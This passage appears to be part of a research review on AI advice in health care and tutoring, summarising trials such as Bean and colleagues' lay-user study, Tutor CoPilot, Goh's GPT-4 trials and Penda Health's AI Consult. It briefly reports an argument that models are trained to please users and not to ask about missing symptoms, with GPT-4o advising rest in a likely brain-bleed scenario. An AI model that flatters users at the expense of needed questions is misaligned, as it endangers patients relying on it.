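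Adam Mahdi, one of the study's leaders, told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". That fits the results for naming conditions, but it fits less well for choosing what to do, because the models alone chose wrongly in more than four cases out of ten. That choice probably matters more to a patient than the name of the condition.

### Where the information was lost

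Information was lost in both directions. The researchers searched the conversations for relevant conditions, so the correct answer can be traced from the model to the user.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often in conversations with users than when researchers asked them directly. Users' final answers included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the conversations did, so the larger drop was in what people took from the model. The first drop may be partly due to the difference in task, since the researchers asked for relevant conditions, while a user might ask only whether stress could cause a headache.

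Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those conversations. One person with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. Two others, whose scenario involved bleeding around the brain, described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One mentioned that the headache had started suddenly and received the correct advice to seek emergency care. The other left this out, and GPT-4o recommended lying down in a dark room.

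A doctor would have asked how the headache began. Patients often can't know which symptoms matter, so it seems unfair to blame them alone for the missing information. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the models had the knowledge to ask but were trained to continue the given text and to please users, and neither goal leads them to check for what was left out.

The models also made it hard to pick out good advice. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if users had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained their choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident".

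A small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026) suggests why patients find it hard to check an AI's answers. Five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in the style of patients. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, but the lay people rated all three chatbots favourably, with little difference between them. Most of the lay raters were young and all were students or graduates, so other patients might find checking harder.

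Bean and colleagues' participants weren't ill, and they knew their symptoms only from a page of text. Real patients can answer questions about their own pain more easily, but they may also be frightened or confused, so they could do better or worse than the participants did. Replacing the participants with a second language model didn't solve this problem. The model named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its results for each scenario were unrelated to the human participants' results.

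### Letting the AI lead the conversation

If people don't know what to ask or mention, the agent could take more of the lead. *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of doing this in health coaching, on topics such as sleep and fitness. A directive agent constantly offers solutions, instructions and feedback, as ordinary chatbots tend to do. An interrogative agent asks the questions, and the user mostly answers until the agent makes a recommendation. A facilitative agent helps people find their own solutions by asking for context and making suggestions. The word "directive" can be confusing because a user may direct the AI by setting the task while the AI directs the conversation by giving advice.

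The team interviewed 11 human coaches and built five agents on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro: one directive, two interrogative and two facilitative. The directive agent needed only a simple prompt. Before each reply, the other four made separate yes-or-no decisions, such as whether it was time to recommend something, and then wrote the reply based on those decisions. The facilitative agents also checked whether the conversation had reached a reasonable end. One interrogative and one facilitative agent also had instructions based on the coaches' advice, such as to establish the person's goal first and then ask about constraints, preferences and barriers.

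Thirty-one people each talked to all five agents and ranked them. Nineteen participants placed one facilitative agent in their top two and 18 placed the other there, compared with 13 for the directive agent. The interrogative agents did worst, and users ended more than half of the conversations with them early. One participant felt the conversation was one-sided. Substance, such as understanding the person's goal and giving relevant recommendations, seemed to matter more than an encouraging tone.

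This is modest evidence for sharing the lead. The differences between the facilitative and directive agents amount to five or six people, and the study measured preferences and ratings, not whether anyone slept better or exercised more. The Turkish students' misplaced confidence is a good reason not to substitute satisfaction for results. Srinivas and colleagues also found that asking about the motivation behind a goal was associated with lower satisfaction, even though the coaches considered the question important.

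The right style also depends on the task. Someone who wants to exercise more has to follow the plan, so it makes sense for them to help make it. Someone with a sudden, severe headache needs one or two well-chosen questions and then a clear instruction to get emergency care. GPT Tutor resembles the facilitative agents because it asks for the student's thinking, but it has to refuse when the student directly asks for the solution, which a health coach would rarely need to do.

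### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

In education, better models alone seem unlikely to solve the problem. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning effects between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, perhaps because the tasks rarely needed the newer model's abilities. Both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. FutureEd, an education think tank, presents *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper not yet peer-reviewed, as further evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work.

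The design of the practice may matter more. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied maths practice in which students worked towards three correct answers in a row. This requirement alone did not improve scores on a later test. Building AI help into it produced the most encouraging results, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly concerned material students had already practised.

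It is unclear whether the gap has narrowed for medical advice. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was and made major safety errors, especially in acute and high-risk cases. The study didn't involve real users, so it can't show whether people now get better advice from these models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) still cites Bean and colleagues' results from 2024 for how patients fare. It argues that tests should start with the patient's account before anyone has organized it into a case, and should score whether the model asks key questions first and corrects unsafe plans.

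The older models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of the full scenarios, so a more knowledgeable model could improve by five percentage points at most. Most of the possible improvement would come from getting people to report the necessary symptoms and helping them recognise the right answer.

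## What happens when the AI advises and the tutor or clinician decides?

An AI can advise a tutor or clinician without communicating with the learner or patient. Only the professional sees the AI's suggestions, and the professional decides whether to use them. Two tools tested in large trials work this way. Tutor CoPilot suggests replies to tutors during online maths sessions, and AI Consult checks clinicians' notes during patient visits in Kenya.

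| Step | Tutor with Tutor CoPilot | Clinician with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Tutor follows the whole session; software receives the latest messages | Clinician questions and examines the patient; software reads the notes |
| Interpret it | Tutor, with the software's help on request | Clinician; software flags doubts |
| Choose what to do | Tutor | Clinician |
| Carry it out | Tutor sends the message | Clinician prescribes or refers |
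| Check the result | Tutor, and a short test at the end | Clinician and clinic staff |

The tutor or clinician makes the final decision on every message and prescription, and can stop a bad suggestion before it reaches a student or patient. They can also ignore a good one, so better advice doesn't guarantee a better joint result. AI Consult also reverses the usual form of oversight, because the software checks the clinician's choices before they take effect, though the clinician can still overrule it.

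### Three suggestions for the tutor

In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested their tool with FEV Tutor, a company whose tutors teach by text chat. A tutor who wants help clicks a button. The software replaces names with placeholders and sends a language model the lesson topic and up to ten recent messages. The model writes three replies, each following a different teaching strategy. The tutor can pick one, edit it, ask for a new version or choose another strategy from a list, and the student sees only what the tutor sends.

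The method for generating replies comes from *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, the study of how experienced tutors respond to mistakes. Wang and colleagues let the tutor choose the strategy, partly because that study found that models tend to repeat the same few. The tutor also knows things that ten messages don't contain. If the student who wrote 2x + 3 = 14 made the same mistake yesterday, her tutor may remember it and skip the gentle hint. In pilot tests, tutors preferred suggestions based on more of the conversation, but sending more text to an outside company exposes more about the student.

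The trial ran from late March to mid-May 2024 in nine schools in the southern United States. It included 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 who had performed below grade level. About half of the tutors, chosen at random, had access to the tool. Students worked with whichever tutor was free when they logged in, so a student could have a tutor with the tool one day and a tutor without it the next.

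Each session could end with an "exit ticket", a short test that students must pass to move on to the next lesson. Students passed in 66% of sessions with assisted tutors and 62% of sessions with unassisted tutors. The gain has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 percentage points, based on the standard error.

These figures count every session in which the tutor had access to the tool, even if they never clicked the button. Wang and colleagues estimate that actually using the tool raised the pass rate by 14 points. Together, the two estimates imply that tutors used it in fewer than a third of the sessions. The 14-point estimate depends on the assumption that the tool helps only in sessions where the tutor clicks. It is too high if tutors learned better habits from the tool and applied them in other sessions.

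The cost was about $20 per tutor a year, compared with at least $4,800 per teacher for a conventional coaching programme. The $20 figure is based on rather light use in the trial, so heavier use would cost more.

The researchers trained software to classify the tutors' messages to see how the teaching had changed. In relative terms, assisted tutors asked students to explain their reasoning about 10% more often, while unassisted tutors gave generic encouragement about 10% more often. Requests to explain made up only about 3% of tutors' messages, so the increase was roughly three per thousand messages. That seems a small change to account for the whole gain in pass rates. Clearer explanations may have contributed, since tutors praised the tool's wording in interviews, although they found some suggestions "too smart" for the students' grade level.

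The trial found no significant improvement in end-of-year test scores, which the researchers had originally planned to use to judge the tool. They suggest this was because the trial was short and students constantly switched tutors, so most had little exposure to the tool. Students' opinions of their tutors didn't change either. The trial therefore supports a claim about passing the lesson's own test, but it doesn't show whether students knew more maths at the end of the year.

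The first preprint, also titled *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), reports larger numbers for the same trial, with 900 tutors and 1,800 students. Those were the numbers at the outset, when each group had 450 tutors and the school district had identified 1,787 students. The 2025 version counts only the 783 tutors who taught a student from the district after the launch and the 1,013 students who had at least one session with a tutor in the study. Both versions analyse 4,136 sessions.

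### When doctors consult a chatbot

Goh and colleagues studied a simpler arrangement, in which a doctor has a chatbot open and asks it whatever they like. They ran two randomized trials between November 2023 and April 2024 with GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their normal sources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who didn't know which doctors had GPT-4 scored the whole answer, so sound reasoning earned credit even if the final diagnosis was wrong.

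Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, far higher than the doctors who had access to it.

The doctors may have worded their questions poorly, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions. The trial didn't test any of these explanations. To test them, researchers would have to trace each diagnosis from the model's reply to the doctor's answer, much as Bean and colleagues did with lay users.

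The 92% is also weaker evidence for leaving diagnosis to the AI than it seems. The researchers had refined the prompt, and human clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of each case, so the model did not have to gather any information. It attempted each of the six cases only three times, and the confidence interval for its lead over doctors without a chatbot runs from 2 to 30 percentage points.

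In the second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors open-ended questions about what they would do for the patients in five cases. Experts had agreed on how to score the answers. This time the doctors with GPT-4 scored at least 6 percentage points higher than those without it. The doctors with GPT-4 also took longer and did no better than GPT-4 alone, according to *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026).

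The two results may differ because the tasks differ. A treatment plan has many parts, and a chatbot's long answer can remind a doctor of a forgotten test or follow-up visit. A diagnosis depends more on whether the doctor takes the right possibility seriously. However, the doctors might have remembered some of the missing parts without a chatbot if they had spent the same extra time.

Later evidence is more favourable to advice. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial designed in response to the earlier finding of no significant benefit in diagnosis, found that doctors did better with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration than with conventional sources. Bokov and colleagues also cite meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with AI assistance did better on average than those without it on several measures of diagnosis. The effects vary with the model, the study design and the type of case,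 and the meta-analyses found substantial risks of bias, including that favourable results are more likely to be published. The earlier finding is therefore a poor guide to what advice can achieve now, but the newer averages may overstate the benefit.

### A tool that interrupts

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see most of the patients. The officers have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and they treat everything from coughs to chest pain. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the AI tool that Penda built for the officers.

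In the first version, from February 2024, officers clicked a button and chose what they wanted feedback on. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically whenever an officer finishes a field in the patient's electronic record, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medicines. The software sends the record so far to GPT-4o with a summary of relevant guidelines, and the model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave their plan unchanged.

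The timing took several attempts to get right. At first, Penda planned to run the check only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Penda also adjusted the threshold for a red alert. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, still triggered one, but Penda relaxed the rules on missing details of the patient's history because the alerts were interrupting officers too often. The green tick was useful too, because officers without it sat waiting in case an alert was coming.

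Penda randomly gave half of the officers in each of 15 clinics access to the new version from January to April 2025. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and a panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main study period, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). These figures imply that errors were still common with the tool, with a diagnostic error in about 29% of visits, compared with about 35% without it, and a treatment error in just under 50%, compared with about 57%.

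The software also ran for the officers without access but hid its alerts from them, so Penda could compare what the AI flagged with what officers did. In the first month, showing officers the alerts was apparently not enough to change their behavior. Visits ended with an unresolved red alert almost as often when officers could see the alerts as when they couldn't, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed each officer how they ranked on resolving alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't.

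Among officers with the tool, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check also fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were learning to avoid mistakes. The officers may also have been learning to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. Their notes became longer, and longer notes could make the same care look better to the physicians rating them. Those physicians also agreed only modestly with each other about which visits contained errors.

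The extra checking made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the calls. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

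Two deaths illustrate the limits of advice. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer who couldn't see the software's red alerts, which called for closer examination. An infant with low oxygen levels died in the AI group, although the software had recommended oxygen. This happened early in the study, when the alerts didn't always appear, and the investigators couldn't establish whether the officer had seen them.

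### Did patients recover more often?

A follow-up trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), made patients' recovery its main outcome. It enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and again randomly assigned the 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

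Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The reversal may be due to where patients were treated. One clinic, for example, treated 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the control group. In absolute terms, the result is consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

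The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious because most patients in primary care get better anyway. The trial could have missed a smaller benefit, and the researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Some officers in the control group may also have used the tool in the earlier study, which had ended only four days before, and remembered what they learned from it.

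Kenyan family physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the records rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the AI group more highly. The University of Birmingham describes this as better decision-making in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. That is probably right, but the physicians judged what officers had written down, and several more concrete measures didn't improve. Officers with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever, or to start treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure.

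The trial also assessed the AI's advice separately from the officers' responses to it. Of 1,000 red alerts, the panel rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of the cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28%. Because the AI's advice was usually good, much of its potential benefit was probably lost when officers didn't fully follow it in their prescriptions. The officers had no extra incentives to act on the alerts, unlike in the main part of the earlier study.

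The tool may still help some patients. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed, in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A trial that counts treatment failures over 14 days might miss a benefit like this, because the child could have seemed well for much longer without the referral.

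### On request, always or only when something looks wrong

Advice on request doesn't interrupt professionals, but they have to realise that they need it. In the lisinopril example, the doctor might see no reason to consult a chatbot and so overlook the patient's daily ibuprofen. Tutor CoPilot has the same weakness, but advice on request suits tutoring better than health care, because a tutor who is stuck for a reply usually knows it, and a mediocre message does less harm than a wrong prescription.

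When advice always appears, tutors don't have to notice that they need it. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* contrasts Tutor CoPilot, which offers three suggestions, with LearnLM, which writes a single draft of each message for a supervising tutor to approve or edit. A single draft is easier to accept without much thought than three replies, which the tutor has to compare. But reading three suggestions before every message would slow the conversation, so a tool that offers several is probably better suited to occasional use.

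Advising only when the software suspects an error saves the professional's attention for the cases that seem to need it. How well this works depends on how often the alarms are false. Suppose that 5 of 100 prescriptions contain a dangerous mistake, and that the software catches four of them but also flags 10 of the 95 safe ones. It interrupts the doctor 14 times, 10 of them unnecessarily. A doctor who gets used to dismissing the false alarms will dismiss the four correct ones too. False alarms can't be the whole explanation at Penda, since the panel rated most red alerts appropriate. Nearly half of the visits triggered a red alert at first, and an officer with a full waiting room may not have had time to act on them all.

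AI Consult combines two of these designs, since the officer can choose whether to look at the advice behind a yellow bell but has to look at the red window. Penda's change from a button to automatic checks suggests that clinicians are more likely to see advice they don't have to ask for. But Penda also changed the thresholds and later added coaching, which makes the effect of the automatic checks hard to isolate. A fair test would randomly assign professionals to different ways of receiving the same advice, and none of these trials did that.

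### Who gains most from advice

In tutoring, the less effective tutors seem to gain most from AI advice. In the Tutor CoPilot trial, students of the lowest-rated third of tutors passed 65% of the time when their tutor had the tool and 56% when their tutor didn't. For students of the least experienced third, the rates were 68% and 61%. The effect shrank as tutors' ratings and experience rose. Students of the lowest-rated tutors with the tool did at least as well as students of the highest-rated tutors without it.

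This makes sense, because the tool offers the kinds of reply that good tutors already give. But the evidence comes from one trial, and the reported significance tests compare tutors with and without the tool within each third. They don't directly test whether the effect differs between the thirds.

The health trials don't clearly show the same pattern. In Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, GPT-4 raised scores by an estimated 3 points for doctors in training and half a point for fully trained ones. The direction is the same as in tutoring, but the groups were very small and neither effect is distinguishable from zero. Agweyu and colleagues planned comparisons by patients' age, their condition and the time of the visit, but not by officers' experience. The Kenyan and American studies differed in the tool, the tasks and how researchers measured success, as well as in clinicians' training,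 so the officers' shorter training may not explain the better records in Kenya.

At Penda, willingness to use the advice may have mattered as much as skill. Most officers got better at resolving red alerts once the coaching began, but those who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had disengaged. If some of them were also the officers who made the most mistakes, the patients who most needed the tool would have benefited least from it. Less skilled professionals have more to learn from good advice but may find it harder to recognise bad advice. A trial that measured officers' skill beforehand, as FEV Tutor's ratings did for tutors, could show which of them benefit.

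## Can an AI and a professional judge as equal partners?

A doctor who reads an AI's suggestion and then decides is taking advice. To be equal partners, the professional and the AI must each form a judgement of the case, the process must reveal their disagreements, and a rule must determine what happens next. Researchers can check for these conditions.

In nearly all the clinical studies, the doctor makes the final decision, even when the AI judges the case as an equal. For example, clinicians in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) first diagnosed 110 rare-disease cases alone. Two weeks later they reviewed the same cases with the model's diagnoses and reasoning, and revised their own answers as they saw fit.

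### AI first or AI second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared two orders in which physicians and an AI could work on a case. They gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases and scoring scheme were the same as in Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial. The AI was GPT-4 with hidden instructions on how to collaborate.

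The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the AI and saw its five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps before writing their own answers. The 43 physicians in the AI-second group first answered using ordinary sources. They then pasted in the case and their answers, saw the AI's analysis, and kept or revised their answers.

To show where the doctor and the AI disagreed, the software produced a table of all the candidate diagnoses, with who had proposed each one (the doctor, the AI or both) and a short critique of the evidence for and against it. The doctor could then discuss the case with the AI. When one doctor pointed out that a patient the AI had described as feverish had a temperature of only 99.6 °F, the AI corrected itself. The AI-second group was supposed to see the table automatically, but the software left it out in 10% of their cases. The table was optional for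 the AI-first group.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary sources | 75% |
| Physicians, AI second | 82% |
| Physicians, AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

The gain over ordinary sources was 6.8 points for AI second (95% interval 4.0 to 9.6) and 9.9 points for AI first (4.7 to 15). The 75% is the score of the AI-second group's first answers, not of a separate control group, so that group's gain compares the same people before and after. Some of them might have improved just by looking at the case again. The AI-first result doesn't have this weakness, because it compares two randomized groups.

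The AI-first group scored 3 points higher than the AI-second group (interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons, and Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as exploratory. In the AI-second group, scores on these parts rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

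Neither group did better than the AI alone. The AI's score comes from only 30 answers, so it is rather uncertain, but there is no sign that the doctors' judgement made the AI's answers more accurate. Working together mostly raised the doctors' scores towards the AI's. As in Goh and colleagues' trial, the AI didn't have to gather any of the facts itself.

Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the collaborative design, because GPT-4 alone had done about as well in the earlier trial. But the doctors in this trial were also more likely to have used generative AI before. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to an ordinary chatbot or the collaborative version.

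### How the first opinion affects the second

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to whatever information comes first. Doctors who see the AI's diagnosis first may anchor on it. Everett and colleagues found that the AI can also anchor on the doctor.

The hidden prompt told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers. The researchers compared the AI's lists with doctors' initial diagnoses in 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the doctor's answers, and in 3% when it hadn't. So neither order reliably produced two independent judgements. A doctor who suspects pneumonia and then sees it on the AI's list may take this as confirmation when the AI is partly repeating the doctor's own idea.

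A simple fix would probably be for the software to send the AI the case alone, save its analysis, and only then add the doctor's answers for comparison. This should work better than telling the AI to ignore answers it has already received.

The doctor's input can also improve the AI's answer. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, a trade-press article, describes a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which the combined input of several physicians helped AI models rank diagnoses. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that such input can make the AI's recommendations better or worse. Sharing the doctor's opinion may therefore make sense if the aim is to get the AI's best answer, but it makes the AI less useful as an independent check.

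In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied anchoring in people. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's estimates along with the image, while the other eight had to record their own opinions first.

The AI put a red triangle on findings it scored at 60% or higher. Findings just above and just below 60% have nearly the same score, so a jump at that point in how often radiologists reported them is probably due to the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 48% of the findings just above the line and 20% of those just below, a difference of 28 percentage points. For those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's results, the figures were 40% and 25%, a difference of 15 points.

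Anchoring helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues separately analyzed the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, where the correct answer is most certain. When the AI was right about these findings, radiologists who saw its output from the start were right 96% of the time, compared with 94% for the others. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Both the differences and the groups were small. For findings that need urgent care, seeing the AI's output from the start made almost no difference to how often radiologists agreed with its flags, perhaps because they examined those findings more carefully.

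A disadvantage of answering first is that people rarely change their minds. After seeing the AI's answers, the eight radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. The AI was more accurate than they were overall, so they must have rejected a lot of good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a similar problem in a study of 227 radiologists, whose accuracy didn't improve on average with AI because they gave its output too little weight.

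### Serial and concurrent work

In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called PULSE on 82 difficult real cases of hormonal and related diseases. PULSE proposes diagnoses in eight separate rounds and merges them into ten candidates. It then searches PubMed, a database of medical research, for evidence on each candidate and uses a summary of the results to make its final diagnosis. Doctors and PULSE each named a main diagnosis and three alternatives, and another language model, GPT-5.1, judged whether these diagnoses matched the correct one.

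PULSE's main diagnosis was correct in 57% of cases. The one senior specialist in the study scored 66%, the eight junior specialists averaged 35%, and the eight residents, who were still in training, averaged 23%.

Five of the junior specialists then worked serially. They made their own diagnosis, reviewed PULSE's output, and could then revise their diagnosis. Their final scores ranged from 48% to 56%. Three other junior specialists and three residents worked concurrently, with PULSE's output available from the start. These specialists scored between 45% and 60%, and the residents between 49% and 62%. Nobody in the serial group did better than PULSE alone, and the best resident in the concurrent group beat it by only four cases out of 82.

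The doctors in the serial group were much more willing to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists. Each of the five corrected between 35% and 47% of the diagnoses they had initially got wrong. They also sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, but all of them fixed more errors than they introduced. This may be because the radiologists had 33 separate answers to reconsider for every image, while these doctors had one difficult case and a reason to think they might have missed something.

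The results for agreement also seem to conflict with those of Fogliato and colleagues. Either the doctor's final diagnosis or PULSE's, but not both, was right in 6% to 15% of cases in the serial group and 12% to 37% in the concurrent group. Huang, Ling and colleagues conclude that concurrent work preserves more independent judgement. That may be true, but the groups were tiny and contained different people, and they don't report assigning people to the groups at random. Fogliato and colleagues' comparison is also small, but it is more convincing because they randomised the order of the images and balanced the groups.

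PULSE seemed especially useful for the rarest diseases, those affecting fewer than one person in 100,000. Junior specialists working alone were right in about 26% of these cases, while the five in the serial group reached 47% to 50% with PULSE. For the least rare diseases in the study, their scores rose by 10 to 35 points.

Huang, Ling and colleagues also describe PULSE's own accuracy as stable regardless of how rare the disease is, but the evidence for this is weak. With each step towards rarer diseases, the odds of a correct diagnosis fell by an estimated 31% for junior specialists and 22% for PULSE. Only the junior specialists' decline was statistically significant, but PULSE gave just one set of answers per case, which makes a real decline harder to detect.

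Other research gives some support to concurrent work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with live AI help and 65% without it. The experiment did not compare live help with serial use of the AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a review of 52 studies, which found that considering the AI's output alongside a person's own assessment worked better than a sequential hand-off.

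### What each order costs in time

Asking for the doctor's opinion first should take longer, because the doctor then has to return to a finished decision. In Everett and colleagues' trial, cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 when the doctor did, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six participants in the doctor-first group who hadn't followed the instructions raised that group's average to 723 seconds, about a minute and a half longer than with the AI first. This is only a rough estimate, because leaving people out after randomization can distort a comparison.

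The veterinary radiologists in both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Huang, Ling and colleagues report no times for either way of working with PULSE. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies and found that working with a model added 0.4 minutes on average, but the interval around that estimate runs from 4.2 minutes saved to 5 minutes added.

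Recording an opinion first may therefore add a minute or two to a doctor's ten-minute case, or perhaps no time at all. That seems worthwhile when a wrong diagnosis would be serious and the AI's errors are hard to spot. A trainee who would otherwise miss the correct diagnosis may benefit more from seeing the AI's list early.

### Letting a formula settle it

A few researchers have taken the final choice away from the doctor. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined diagnoses from physicians and five language models in a weighted vote. They used 2,133 written cases from an online platform and more than 40,000 lists of diagnoses physicians had already submitted there.

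Each diagnosis on a list gets a score equal to the source's weight divided by the diagnosis's rank, and scores for the same diagnosis are added across lists. A source's weight depends on how accurate it was on other cases. Suppose a doctor has a weight of 1 and lists pneumonia first and heart failure second, while a model has a weight of 1.2 and lists a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second. Pneumonia scores 1 + 1.2/2 = 1.6, the clot scores 1.2 and heart failure scores 0.5. Pneumonia has the highest score, even though the model has more weight and ranked the clot first.

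Combining one physician with one model gave better results than either alone, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. The combination works because physicians and models make different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time. Each physician and model answered without seeing anyone else's answer, so anchoring couldn't make their mistakes more alike. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and a physician may have less to add to newer ones.

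*Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes a formula that gives equal weight to the AI's probability of an abnormality and a senior doctor's confidence. With junior doctors, the AI's weight rises to 70%. Senior doctors' accuracy increased from 96.8% to 98.1% with the formula, only slightly better than the AI's average of 97% on its own.

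The main objection to a vote is that the most likely diagnosis isn't always the one to act on first. In the invented example, a good doctor might test for the clot immediately because missing it could kill the patient. Zöller and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't consider the consequences of treatment. They suggest giving the combined list to the responsible physician as a recommendation, or consulting another expert when the physician and the models disagree, either of which would return the decision to a person.

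### Classmates, pupils and co-teachers

In education, an agent can act as a fellow student, a pupil the student teaches, or a second teacher. In CLAIS, an AI speaker joins trainee teachers as a fellow student, but if the trainees trust its explanations without question, they voice no disagreement.

An agent can instead act as a teachable pupil. Suppose the student who turned 2(x + 3) into 2x + 3 teaches the agent her method. The agent applies it to 4(x + 2) = 20, gets x = 4.5, and then shows her that 4(4.5 + 2) is 26, not 20. She has to find out what went wrong. This could be a good exercise, but it isn't an equal partnership, because the agent follows her rule instead of forming its own judgement.

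Co-teaching with an agent could be closer to the arrangement in the medical studies. A teacher and an agent might mark the same essay separately, compare their marks, and ask a colleague to settle large differences. If the teacher sees the agent's mark of 16 out of 20 before reading the essay, anchoring could make the teacher less likely to give it a 12, although the X-ray study can't show how large that effect would be in marking.

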